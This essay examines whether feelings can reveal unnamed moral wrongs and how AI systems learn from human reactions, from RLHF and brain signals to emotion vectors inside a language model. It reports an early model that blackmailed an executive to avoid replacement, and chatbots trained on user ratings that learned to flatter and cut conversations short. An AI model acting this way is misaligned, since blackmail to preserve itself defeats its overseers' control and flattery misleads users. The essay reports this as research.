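Raquel and Nour both end up believing what they feel, but Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, never does. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and his conscience torments him for helping to rob Jim's owner. He sets off to turn Jim in, but when two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't bring himself to tell the truth. He says the man is white, and thinks he has been weak and wicked.

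Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that Huck can give reasons for betraying Jim but none for helping him. Huck just feels sick at the thought of giving Jim up. Bennett describes this as sympathy defeating a bad morality. He contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who suffered nausea and stomach convulsions while directing the murder of millions. Himmler's doctor blamed an inner conflict. Himmler seems to have thought it was admirable to carry on regardless.

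Bennett recommends that people check their principles against their sympathies, but he doesn't think they should always follow their sympathies. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should still hand the child over. He also recommends keeping some principles for days when one is tired or spiteful. Checking principles against sympathies works only if the sympathies are independent enough to conflict with the principles. The theologian Jonathan Edwards thought that the saints in heaven would feel no pity for the damned, because they would know that God had none. Someone who had trained himself to feel like that would learn nothing from the check, because his feelings would completely match his doctrine.

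Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, gives Huck more credit. On her reading, after weeks of talking to Jim, Huck has begun to perceive him as a person like himself, although Huck has never had that thought. He can't betray Jim because of this perception, so he acts for the right reason without knowing it. If she is right, a feeling can respond to exactly what matters morally in a situation even when everything the person believes about it is wrong.

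The rest of the novel makes this harder to accept. Clarke (2020) notes in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that when Jim talks of getting his children out of slavery, Huck sympathizes with the man who owns them. Later, Huck and Tom Sawyer turn Jim's rescue into a game that lasts weeks. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, and Huck is delighted with how well it works when Jim bites on it and damages his teeth. When Jim gives up his chance to escape so that a doctor can treat Tom, Huck concludes that Jim must be "white inside".

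Clarke thinks that on the raft Huck had sensed only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than most slaves. He points out that this explains what Huck told the slave hunters as well as Arpaly's account does. So a feeling can be right about one case and still be a poor guide to the next, because it responds to something too narrow. To decide between the two accounts, we would need to know how Huck felt about many other people, and what Twain tells us about that does not favor Arpaly's.

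### Disgust and being unable to say why

People sometimes trust a feeling they can't defend. In a famous study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told participants about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret, and it brings them closer. An interviewer then argued with anyone who disapproved, mainly by pointing out that nobody was harmed. Stanley and colleagues (2019) report that 20 per cent of participants said at the start that it was OK, and only 32 per cent did by the end. Many of the others ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding* and thought a flash of revulsion caused it.

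If they were right, Raquel would have cause to worry, because she too would say roughly, "I can't explain it, but it's not OK." Stanley and colleagues add that researchers have found similar effects with stories about homosexuality and about eating a pet dog.

But Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, found that people don't believe the story's claims that no harm was done. They asked 24 students to rate parts of the story from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students gave an average of 83 to the claim that the pair would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that it wouldn't damage their relationship and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences for anyone. In a second study, the researchers interviewed 28 students much as Haidt's team had done. Twenty-one disapproved, and 15 of those said at some point that they had no strong reason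 and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 expected the siblings' actions to have bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, most of the students said they had felt under pressure or thought they were supposed to assume that there was no harm.

Some students had also objected that the siblings *could* have come to harm, but dropped this objection when the interviewer insisted that they hadn't. They didn't need to drop it, since we can condemn a drunk driver even if he gets home safely. In a third study, the researchers took account of people's beliefs about harm and the moral standards they accepted, and estimated the rate of genuine dumbfounding at about zero.

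Their samples were small, and all the participants were students. But the second study clearly shows how an interviewer can make people seem to have no reasons by ruling out the ones they have. Something similar may have happened to Carmita Wood at the benefits office, where officials dismissed her reasons as personal. So if someone can't defend a feeling to a sceptical stranger, that isn't much of an objection to the feeling. The result also makes dumbfounding weaker evidence that feelings can detect wrongs by themselves, since the students seem to have had ordinary reasons all along.

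Experiments on *incidental* disgust test a different worry, that feelings from an irrelevant source affect moral judgments. For example, researchers might give someone a bitter drink and then ask how wrong it is to steal. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, combined 50 such studies, published and unpublished. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which is very little. When they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect disappeared (−0.01). A later paper, *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, found no direct effect in two studies with 1,412 participants. Mancini (2025) describes the debate about how disgust and morality are related as unresolved, including whether "moral disgust" is real disgust or just a way of talking. But these experiments suggest that Raquel needn't worry much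 that a bad cocktail caused her anger at the man.

These experiments don't address the more serious problem of disgust at the thing people condemn, rather than at a nasty smell. Many white Americans used to find interracial couples disgusting, and many people still feel this way about same-sex couples. The sight of such a couple seemed wrong to them immediately and without argument, which is just how defenders of moral perception describe seeing a wrong.

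Anger at losing a privilege can be equally sincere. Huck's father, Pap, flies into a rage when he learns that a black man from Ohio is entitled to vote, and swears never to vote again. As far as we can tell, he feels wronged. Pap is also poor, and most of the town looks down on him, so he may have real grievances but blame the wrong person for them. Srinivasan mentions a modern equivalent, an unemployed coal miner who wrongly blames immigrants for the loss of his job. A rule that we should trust the anger of people at the bottom would not help us much in judging either man's anger.

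### When feelings learn, and when they don't

In "The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale" (2014), Peter Railton argues that feelings deserve more trust than Haidt's account suggests, because they come from a system that learns. People form expectations about what will happen, often without noticing, and adjust them when they are wrong. An experienced driver may slow down before she can say what bothered her about the car ahead. Her unease draws on thousands of hours of driving, and would have been different if those hours had gone differently.

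This gives Raquel a better reason to trust her anger than insulation does. Her belief that a squeeze is flattering came mostly from what other people said, but her unease may have come from what she has seen, such as men turning nasty when a friend wasn't interested. If so, the feeling contains information that her beliefs leave out.

Experience corrects a feeling only if the person finds out when it was wrong. Someone who is disgusted by same-sex couples will probably avoid them, and so miss the ordinary contact that might have changed how he feels. Nour may never learn whether her host was racist. If she can't check most of her other hunches either, it is hard to see how she could have become as reliable as Srinivasan supposes, unless friends who had been in similar situations helped her interpret them.

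People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. A woman who gets into trouble whenever she objects to something may become less bothered by it because of the trouble, not because she was wrong to be bothered. Someone can learn accurately what happens to him without learning anything about what he does to others. Slave owners had a lifetime of experience of slavery, but they mostly learned that it was profitable and that they could silence slaves who complained.

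Even good learning may not spread very far. The weeks on the raft changed how Huck felt about Jim, but he spent no such time with Jim's wife and children, and he went on thinking of them as property.

### Ways to check a feeling

Alison Jaggar's test of which emotions are appropriate is too vague to help Raquel much. Other checks are more practical, but each can fail in its own way.

The women in Ithaca relied on agreement among people in a similar position. Agreement can be strong evidence if people's feelings are independent. Suppose a woman is twice as likely to feel angry after being squeezed if the squeeze was a wrong than if it wasn't. One woman's anger then doubles the odds that it was a wrong. Five women's anger multiplies the odds by 2⁵, or 32, as long as nothing but the squeeze connects their reactions. If they are angry only because all five went to the same sermon, their combined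 anger only roughly doubles the odds. A whole town's disgust at an interracial couple may be no stronger as evidence than one person's, because they all learned it together.

Raquel would fail this check on the night itself, since none of her friends is angry. She might do better to ask women whom strangers have squeezed, rather than women in general. It also matters who speaks for a group. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues that deferring to marginalised groups in practice gives disproportionate power to their elite members (*Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, Jacobin, 2022). If a company asked its female executives whether its cleaners had anything to complain about, it might get a confident but wrong answer.

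A feeling might also deserve more trust if it persists after the person learns more about what happened. Silva imagines that the man who squeezed Raquel was visually impaired and had been feeling his way in the dark. If Raquel found this out, her anger ought to fade. But insulated emotions can persist no matter what the person learns.

Asking which details change the feeling would be more revealing. Arpaly has an example of an extremist who refrains from killing a woman only because she is Jewish, as he is. He does the right thing, but he would kill her if she were not Jewish. Similarly, disgust at an interracial couple goes away if we change one partner's race, but doesn't depend on how the partners treat each other. Raquel's anger would presumably depend on whether the man meant to do it and whether she had shown any interest in him. This check can't be entirely neutral, because someone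 has to decide which details ought to matter. A secretary may reasonably mind a hand on her shoulder more when it is her boss's. But people can often agree on which details matter before they agree on whether an act was wrong.

Requiring an identifiable harm would rule out most disgust at other people's relationships, but it would also rule out some real wrongs. The professor's jiggling hand did Carmita Wood no damage that she could have shown a doctor that day. People also tend to find harm in whatever they already condemn. Nearly all the students who disapproved of Julie and Mark expected the relationship to suffer, but we can't be sure that this was why they disapproved. Pap could point to a harm too, since a vote counts for slightly less when more people have one, but he couldn't show that he had any right to keep others from voting.

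Discussion can combine these checks, because other people may know facts that Raquel doesn't and ask questions she hasn't considered. Srinivasan stresses that oppressed people rarely work out their situation alone. But Royzman's interviews show that talk can change what people are willing to say while hardly changing what they believe. In another of Srinivasan's cases, Charles, a working-class fellow of an Oxford college, complains that his colleagues call him "Chavvy Charles". The head of the college, who says he is also from a working-class family, kindly explains that this is just playful and Charles is being oversensitive. If Charles had agreed out of politeness, an observer might have thought that his feeling had failed the test of discussion. Discussion is a better check when nobody in the room has power over anybody else's job, and when people write down what they felt before hearing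 from the others.

How much Raquel has to check also depends on what she wants to do. She needs hardly any evidence to avoid the man for the rest of the evening, and not much more to ask her friends whether they ever feel the same. She would need much more to have him thrown out of the bar. Pap's anger would have been far less dangerous if he had only stayed home on election day.

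## What have machines learned from human reactions so far?

Most AI systems that learn human values today do so from verbal judgments, so they would have no record of Raquel's anger, Huck's nausea or the pain in Carmita Wood's arm. A smaller line of research uses reaction data, from brain recordings to heart emojis. These signals measure quite different things, and hardly any of them come from people who were being wronged at the time.

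### Ranked answers and written principles

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text, and its developer then adjusts it with human feedback. In the standard method, annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, following the developer's guidelines. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that reproduces the annotators' choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88 per cent. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

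Companies also write principles down. According to its April 2025 post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI starts from a document called the Model Spec and uses feedback from users to teach its models how to apply it. Anthropic has a similar document, which it calls a constitution, and has had models use it to criticise and rewrite their own answers.

This data reflects some feeling, since an annotator may mark an answer down because it makes her uneasy. But it records only which answer she chose, and she already had guidelines on what to look for. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that expert annotators may not want the same things as the product's users.

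### Brain signals

When people see a mistake, their own or somebody else's, their brain's electrical activity briefly changes in a characteristic way. Researchers call this change an error-related potential and detect it with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The response is involuntary, so the person doesn't have to press a button or say anything.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this signal to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a red can from a table and put it down at a marked spot without hitting other objects. A small neural network, the decoder, estimated the probability p that a stretch of the observer's EEG contained an error-related potential. The arm received a reward of 1 − p, so a p of 0.9 gave a reward of 0.1. The arm also received rewards for finishing the task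 and penalties for collisions.

The recordings came from a public dataset that Stefan Ehrlich and Gordon Cheng described in 2019. Twelve people had watched a robot violate their expectations. Kim's team trained the arm in three ways and compared how often it succeeded in the last third of training. With only sparse rewards (rewards for success and penalties for collisions), it never succeeded. With dense rewards, designed by hand to keep the arm close to an ideal path, it succeeded 54 per cent of the time. With sparse rewards and the brain signal together, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time. Kim's team calls this comparable to dense rewards, which is generous, although the results varied so much that some of the gap may be noise.

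The twelve people never saw the simulated arm, because Kim and colleagues trained it by replaying old recordings. The simulation must have had some way of matching recordings to movements, and that matching probably explains much of what the arm learned. The study shows that a robot can learn from a rather noisy signal (the decoder was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time for most people), but not that the arm learned what those people wanted. The team hoped to capture preferences such as wanting a robot to keep a comfortable distance from nearby objects, but they judged the arm's path against one they had fixed in advance.

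A follow-up study, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), varied how much the brain signal counted. Here the reward from the brain was 0.5 − p, so an undecided decoder added nothing. The researchers multiplied this reward by a weight and added it to the sparse rewards. The arm succeeded 22 per cent of the time without the brain signal, 37 per cent at a weight of 0.3, and only 14 per cent at 0.5. At the highest weight it also had the fewest collisions, apparently because it had become too cautious to finish the job, and an observer has little to object to when an arm attempts so little.

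Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen. Movement disrupts fNIRS less than it disrupts EEG, but the signal lags five to seven seconds behind events. The team recorded 25 people who watched or steered software agents that played Flappy Bird, landed a spacecraft or moved a block with a robot arm. When people only watched, the agent performed well at first and then began to choose bad actions.

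Classifiers then estimated from the blood-oxygen signal how well the agent was doing. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of failures a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 67 per cent when distinguishing two levels of performance and 46 per cent for three. These scores are modest, but they improved when the classifier first learned from a small amount of the same person's data. Santaniello and colleagues had not yet used the signal to train an agent.

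The labels in the fNIRS study came from the agent's performance, not from what anyone thought of it. So the classifiers learned how people's brains respond to play that the researchers had defined as bad.

From either method, a machine can learn at most that something did not go as the observer expected or as the task required. An error-related potential may follow a harmless slip, and it doesn't indicate whether anyone has been treated badly. People are also less surprised by what they are used to. Cathy Edmondson, the nurse who came to accept harassment from doctors as an everyday thing, would presumably have shown a weaker and weaker error response to it.

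### Viewers who report their feelings

Researchers can also ask people how they feel. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues did this on a large scale in *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) because they were worried about video recommendations. Content that makes people angry or envious can keep them watching, so a system that maximises viewing time may make its users miserable. The team wanted video models to predict how a clip would make someone feel.

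Their first dataset, Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE), has 61,046 silent clips of about 14 seconds each. About 13 online workers watched each clip, chose from a list of 27 emotions the ones it most strongly evoked, and rated the intensity of each from 1 to 10. The models learned to predict the whole spread of answers, so a clip that amused most viewers and frightened a few would count as both amusing and frightening.

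The second dataset, Video to Valence (V2V), uses 26,670 of the same clips, compared in pairs only by which is more pleasant. The models learned from these comparisons with the formula that reward models use for ranked answers, except that the score represented pleasantness.

The best model's top guess was among viewers' three strongest emotions for 68.9 per cent of the VCE clips, while always guessing amusement would have scored 35.7 per cent. On V2V, the best model picked the more pleasant clip 86.7 per cent of the time. It scored only about 63 per cent if it had not first learned to recognise human actions, so it was probably using what people in the clips were doing to predict how viewers would feel.

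These results are several years old, and later systems rely much more on language. StimuVAR (2024), for instance, uses a language model that takes video as input. It predicts a viewer's emotional reaction and explains what caused it. Some of the people behind VCE later fitted similar scores to the choices that language models make.

A learner trained on reactions labeled with the 27 words is still limited by a vocabulary. The list, which comes from a 2017 study by Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, includes anger, disgust and awkwardness, but not resentment, indignation, shame or guilt. A worker who resented the way a man in a clip treated his secretary could report only that she was angry. The comparisons in V2V need no emotion words, but they record only valence.

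V2V also leaves out disagreement. Mazeika and colleagues kept a comparison only if at least eight of nine workers agreed on it, which is a reasonable way to get clean data. But if three of the nine had found a clip of office banter unpleasant because they had been the target of similar banter, the researchers would have discarded that comparison. They also say that the workers may not represent other cultures, and they discourage using the data in real products.

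### Hearts and thumbs

Chatbot users often react to answers without being asked. Han's team at Meta used one such reaction, the heart that people can add to a message from the company's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would receive a heart, then used that prediction, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a chatbot.

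In a test, three versions of the chatbot each answered at least a million prompts from real users. Hearts became 9.7 per cent more common when the heart reward had a weight of 0.1, and 28 per cent more common at a weight of 0.3. Even the larger increase only raised the rate from about 0.1 per cent of messages to 0.128 per cent. The helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent at the lower weight and 16 per cent at the higher one.

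The chatbot also said "bye" more often, in 2.0 per cent of messages at the lower weight and 2.8 per cent at the higher one, up from 0.72 per cent. People often add a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so training rewarded the chatbot for ending conversations. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and got a cheerful farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

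In another of the paper's examples, a user said they were unhappy. The reward model scored a reply that ended with reassurance and a list of resources above one that ended by asking what was on the user's mind. It was probably right about which reply people would heart. But someone in Wood's position in 1974, who needed to work out what was wrong, might have found the question more useful.

Han and colleagues also considered other signals, such as whether people return to the chatbot. They warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from any one response. A resignation would be even harder to trace to its cause, because it may follow years of incidents.

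OpenAI had a more public failure on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" because it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

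In a longer explanation on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but the company thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal (Willison, 2025). Because several things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

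A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI pointed out. But people also like to hear that they are right. A man who asks a chatbot whether he should stop commenting on a colleague's clothes may well give it a thumbs-up for telling him he is just being friendly. The colleague can't rate that answer because they aren't in the conversation.

### Calls from animals

Some classifiers learn from the calls of animals, which have no words. In 2022 Elodie Briefer and colleagues published a study of 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, recorded at various points between birth and slaughter. A neural network using images of the sound distinguished positive calls from negative ones with about 92 per cent accuracy. In 2025 researchers including Briefer reported about 89 per cent accuracy across seven species of hoofed animals, including cows, sheep, goats and horses.

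The pigs could not say how they felt, so the researchers labelled each call by its situation. They counted situations such as suckling and being reunited with other pigs as positive, and those such as castration and isolation as negative. These assumptions are sensible, but they mean the network learned from situations that people already believed to be good or bad for pigs. If a routine distressed the pigs without anyone suspecting it, the researchers would have mislabelled the calls they recorded during it.

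The classifiers are good evidence that a machine can detect valence in a voice without relying on words. But they detect only valence, which isn't enough to identify a wrong. Some of the negative calls came from piglets that were being crushed, as happens when a sow lies down on her young, and a piglet can be in serious trouble this way without its mother having wronged it.

### Faces and bodies

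A machine that could read resentment from a person's face would have something much closer to felt wrongness than a squeal or a heart emoji. Companies have sold software for reading emotions from faces for years, but the science behind it is weak. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who began with different views of emotion, published a review of more than a thousand studies. They asked whether people who feel an emotion reliably make the expected face, and whether people who make that face generally feel that emotion.

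The answer to both questions was mostly no. Angry adults scowled perhaps three times in ten, and people also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache. Much of the older evidence came from experiments that asked people to match photographs of actors to a short list of emotion words. People agreed much less when they had to describe the faces in their own words.

Later studies have mostly supported this. A 2021 meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols found that people who felt one of the basic emotions usually did not show the facial expression supposed to go with it. A more encouraging study that year, by Cowen and colleagues, used a neural network to look for sixteen types of facial expression in six million videos from 144 countries. It found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world. Faces therefore carry information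 about the situation a person is in, but this doesn't establish what any one person feels. The network had also learned its sixteen types from human labels.

Heart rate, sweating and other bodily measures are no better for identifying particular emotions. Erika Siegel, Barrett and others combined about 200 laboratory studies in 2018 and did not find a distinct bodily pattern for anger, fear or any other emotion they examined.

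Faces can still help when there are only a few things to react to. Yuchen Cui and colleagues filmed people watching a simulated taxi pick up passengers or run into obstacles, and paid them according to how well the taxi did. A model could partly infer from their expressions which events were good. Santaniello and colleagues point out that some such methods need people to adjust their expressions deliberately, which makes the expressions less like spontaneous reactions.

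Resentment at work is much harder to detect. Software that confuses anger with concentration is unlikely to tell resentment from ordinary frustration. People also often have good reasons to hide what they feel. Janet Oestreich put up with her boss for six months because she needed the money, and she probably didn't scowl at him often.

### The European ban

The European Union restricts this technology partly because of doubts about the science and partly because of the imbalance of power between employers and employees. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* quotes Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and is still in force. Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice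 (Article 5 EU AI Act)* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

The European Commission published guidelines on 4 February 2025, and Technology's Legal Edge (2025) expects some difficulty in applying their finer distinctions. For example, according to Biometric Update, a system is allowed to detect a smile but not to infer that the person is happy. CMS's examples of what the law forbids include a call centre tracking its employees' anger by webcam and voice, and emotion recognition during recruitment. Under the guidelines, the exceptions are narrow, so general monitoring of stress at work doesn't count as a safety measure.

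According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and seems to leave out the inference of intentions. Emotion recognition in settings the ban doesn't cover, such as shops, is generally legal but counts as high-risk, which brings other obligations.

An employer in the EU therefore couldn't legally use a camera to find out whether someone in Wood's job was distressed, even if he meant to help her. This is probably good, since many employers would use the information for other purposes. But it means evidence of distress at work will have to come mostly from sources such as complaints, sick notes and resignation letters. The ban doesn't cover software that analyses what employees write, because this kind of writing isn't biometric data.

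### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Language models have learned a great deal about human reactions from writing, without anyone setting out to collect reaction data. Representing that a customer is angry helps a model predict what she will write next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, where they work.

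The researchers chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each about a character who felt that emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity. For each word, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result, after some cleaning up, was a pattern they call an emotion vector.

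The vectors responded to situations that didn't mention an emotion. When a user wrote that a colleague had taken credit for her work and been promoted for it, the vector for "angry" became active. The team also varied only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, and the vector for "afraid" became more active as the dose became more dangerous. The main differences between the vectors matched what psychologists find in people. The largest was between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and the next was roughly between calm and intense ones.

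The vectors also affected what the model did. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a score, similar to a chess rating. Increasing the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and increasing "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* reports that it resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time, and did so more often when the researchers increased the "desperate" vector.

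Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions and do not claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a reply from June 2026, finds only partial support even for the functional claim. It argues that emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the vectors only change what the model writes.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a doubt about the evidence from the stories. The researchers had told the model not to use the emotion word, but a story about desperation will still contain many related words, such as those about arrest or losing a job. A much simpler method, which only averages fixed numbers recording which words tend to appear near each other, picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51 per cent of similar stories, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing.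 Recognising the emotion in a story is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned more than which words go with which emotions. The simpler method can't explain the painkiller test, where the words hardly changed, or the effect of the vectors on the model's choices, and these results are stronger evidence.

The study also started from a list of words, so it could find only emotions that already have English names. Messages about betrayal or violation activated several vectors at once, a little like Susan Madar's mixture of feeling insulted and flattered. But nobody has shown that such a mixture is specific to one kind of act.

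Zare (2026) points out in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that we can test whether a model's representation of a fact is accurate, but we have no such test for a representation of anger. Zare thinks the nearest thing to accuracy is appropriateness, which is close to fittingness, and that this is a question about norms, not facts. Christine Tappolet would presumably say that anger can be accurate in the ordinary way, if the act really was an offence. On either view, we can't tell whether a model's "angry" vector has responded to the right things until we know which acts deserve anger.

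### Adding feelings to a moral question

Emotion also affects language models' moral judgments. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 debatable situations from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and added a feeling to each one. For instance, a parent who had cut a teenage daughter off from the internet did it "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in another. Seven models rated each version from 1 (clearly wrong) to 7 (entirely acceptable).

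Positive emotions mostly made the acts seem more acceptable and negative ones less. The effect was largest for Qwen-3-8B, a small model, whose ratings rose by 1.21 points on average with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. The ratings of GPT-5.1, a much larger model, changed by only 0.12 and 0.24.

A second test used claims with a known right answer. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Adding a negative emotion made Llama-3.1-8B rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-5.1.

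Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 without an added emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one, so they did not share the models' tendency to rate people lower for feeling bad. But four is a very small sample, and the raters differed a lot from one another.

Taking the feeling into account is sometimes reasonable. Someone who acts with remorse may deserve a milder judgment than someone who acts with pride, and the models tended to rate remorseful acts as more acceptable, although remorse is unpleasant. But if a woman has cheated on her boyfriend, feeling sad doesn't entitle her to dinner from him. A small model that changes its answer in a case like that seems to be responding to the valence of a word.

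The added emotion always belongs to the person who acted. Saim and Jiang did not test descriptions that mention how the daughter felt.

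## Could a learner trained on reactions register a wrong that has no name?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a machine can pick out a kind of wrong that its developers had no word for. There is a fairly simple argument that one could. If the victims of an unnamed wrong react to it, their reactions will differ from what the named features of their situation would lead anyone to expect, and a value learner can search for that difference without knowing its cause. If the learner then treats those cases as a class and gives them lower value, it has registered the wrong, even if it has no label for it.

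### Distress that the named features don't explain

Suppose researchers have descriptions of thousands of incidents at work and a record of how distressed each person felt. They train a simple model to predict each person's distress using only features people already have names for, such as long hours, shouting or a dirty office. They then subtract the model's prediction from the distress the person reported, which leaves what statisticians call a residual.

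One woman's residual means very little, since something unrelated, such as poor sleep, may have affected her reaction. But if large residuals keep turning up in incidents that share a feature the list doesn't cover, and that feature also predicts distress in incidents the researchers had set aside, the list has probably left something out, as a 1974 list would have left out sexual advances from a boss.

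The model's simplicity matters here because a more flexible model, with access to every detail, might predict the women's distress correctly and leave no residual. It would have learned the pattern, but nobody would have a reason to look for it.

Peter Railton, who defended human feelings as the product of learning, is also hopeful about machines. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he points out that language systems have learned a good deal of grammar that nobody programmed into them by building predictive models of large amounts of text. He suggests that a system that had to predict how people behave towards one another might learn ethically relevant structure in the same way, because people's goals, intentions and injuries help explain what they do next. He doesn't think the system would need feelings, just as a program can translate a wistful line of French poetry well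 without feeling nostalgic.

But someone can predict people well without caring what happens to them. A man who harasses his secretaries may be very good at predicting which of them will keep quiet. Railton allows for this by requiring the system to give other people's goals weight of their own when it evaluates an action. So learning to predict might lead the system to group these cases together, but something else has to make it assign them a lower value, such as a developer's decision that distress counts against an outcome.

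Researchers have used a similar method to find norms. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a machine could identify a society's norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), simulated agents do this. A newcomer assumes that most of the others follow a shared set of norms, and infers those norms from when the others comply and when they don't. The agents quickly learned rules about managing resources and compensating those who work for the common good.

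This shows that a learner can find a pattern nobody has described to it. But it learns what a society accepts, and that usually includes the wrongs the society hasn't named. A newcomer to Carmita Wood's laboratory who reasoned like these agents might have inferred that secretaries are supposed to put up with how professors treat them. Unexplained distress is a more promising signal because it can be evidence against a norm that nearly everyone follows.

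Few papers from 2025 and 2026 discuss this question directly. Most related work applies Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice to concepts that somebody already has. *Equity Bias* (2026) applies it to AI systems that lack the concepts to interpret marginalised people's experiences. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) applies it to gaps in a language's training data, such as isiZulu text with no terms for dinosaurs or evolution. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026) is about targeted advertising that keeps useful concepts from some audiences, and *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, found that many people don't realise that helpful resources exist. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) comes closest to measuring such injustices, by treating them as shortfalls from an ideal. But someone has to describe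 the ideal to calculate the shortfall. With an unnamed wrong, the ideal includes a concept that nobody has yet, so nobody can fully describe it.

### Four conditions

The argument works only if the victims feel something, someone records what they feel, the learner can tell it from other distress, and training does not erase it.

The evidence on numbing shows that victims sometimes feel nothing, or nothing they would report. When they do feel something, the record of it may be split, as Wood's was between her doctors and her employer. Employers could collect better records by monitoring their staff, but that might wrong people too, and the European Union has banned the most direct ways of doing it.

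Telling one kind of distress from another is harder still. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined conversations with chatbots about values or controversial topics, in which people chose between responses and explained their choices in their own words. Only 11.4 per cent of the explanations said that a response fitted the person's values. General quality mattered more, and people did not consistently mention values more often when the responses differed more in the values they expressed. These people were choosing between answers rather than reporting distress, but if values explain so little of what people say about controversial topics, a record of unhappiness at work will contain a great deal besides wrongs. A large residual could come from a draughty corridor if draughts were not on the list.

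A learner that has found the right pattern can lose it in later training. Developers usually train a system in stages, and the last stage often relies on verbal judgments. If annotators in 1974 had marked the professor's behaviour as harmless flirting, that stage would have taught the system to judge it the same way. Training on users' ratings can also reward flattery, as it apparently did with GPT-4o. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients in the moment rather than what helps them over time. A woman who asked an assistant trained this way about her boss might be told that he probably meant well.

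### A constructed example

An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions can fail. Suppose people rate their distress from 0 to 10, and the named features of repeated unwanted advances (a man stands close, gives compliments, finds reasons to visit) predict a rating of 2.

| Who gives the rating | Predicted | Reported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters together | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Targets of the advances | 2 | 6 | 4 |
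| People losing an unfair privilege | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Targets who have gone numb | 2 | 2 | 0 |

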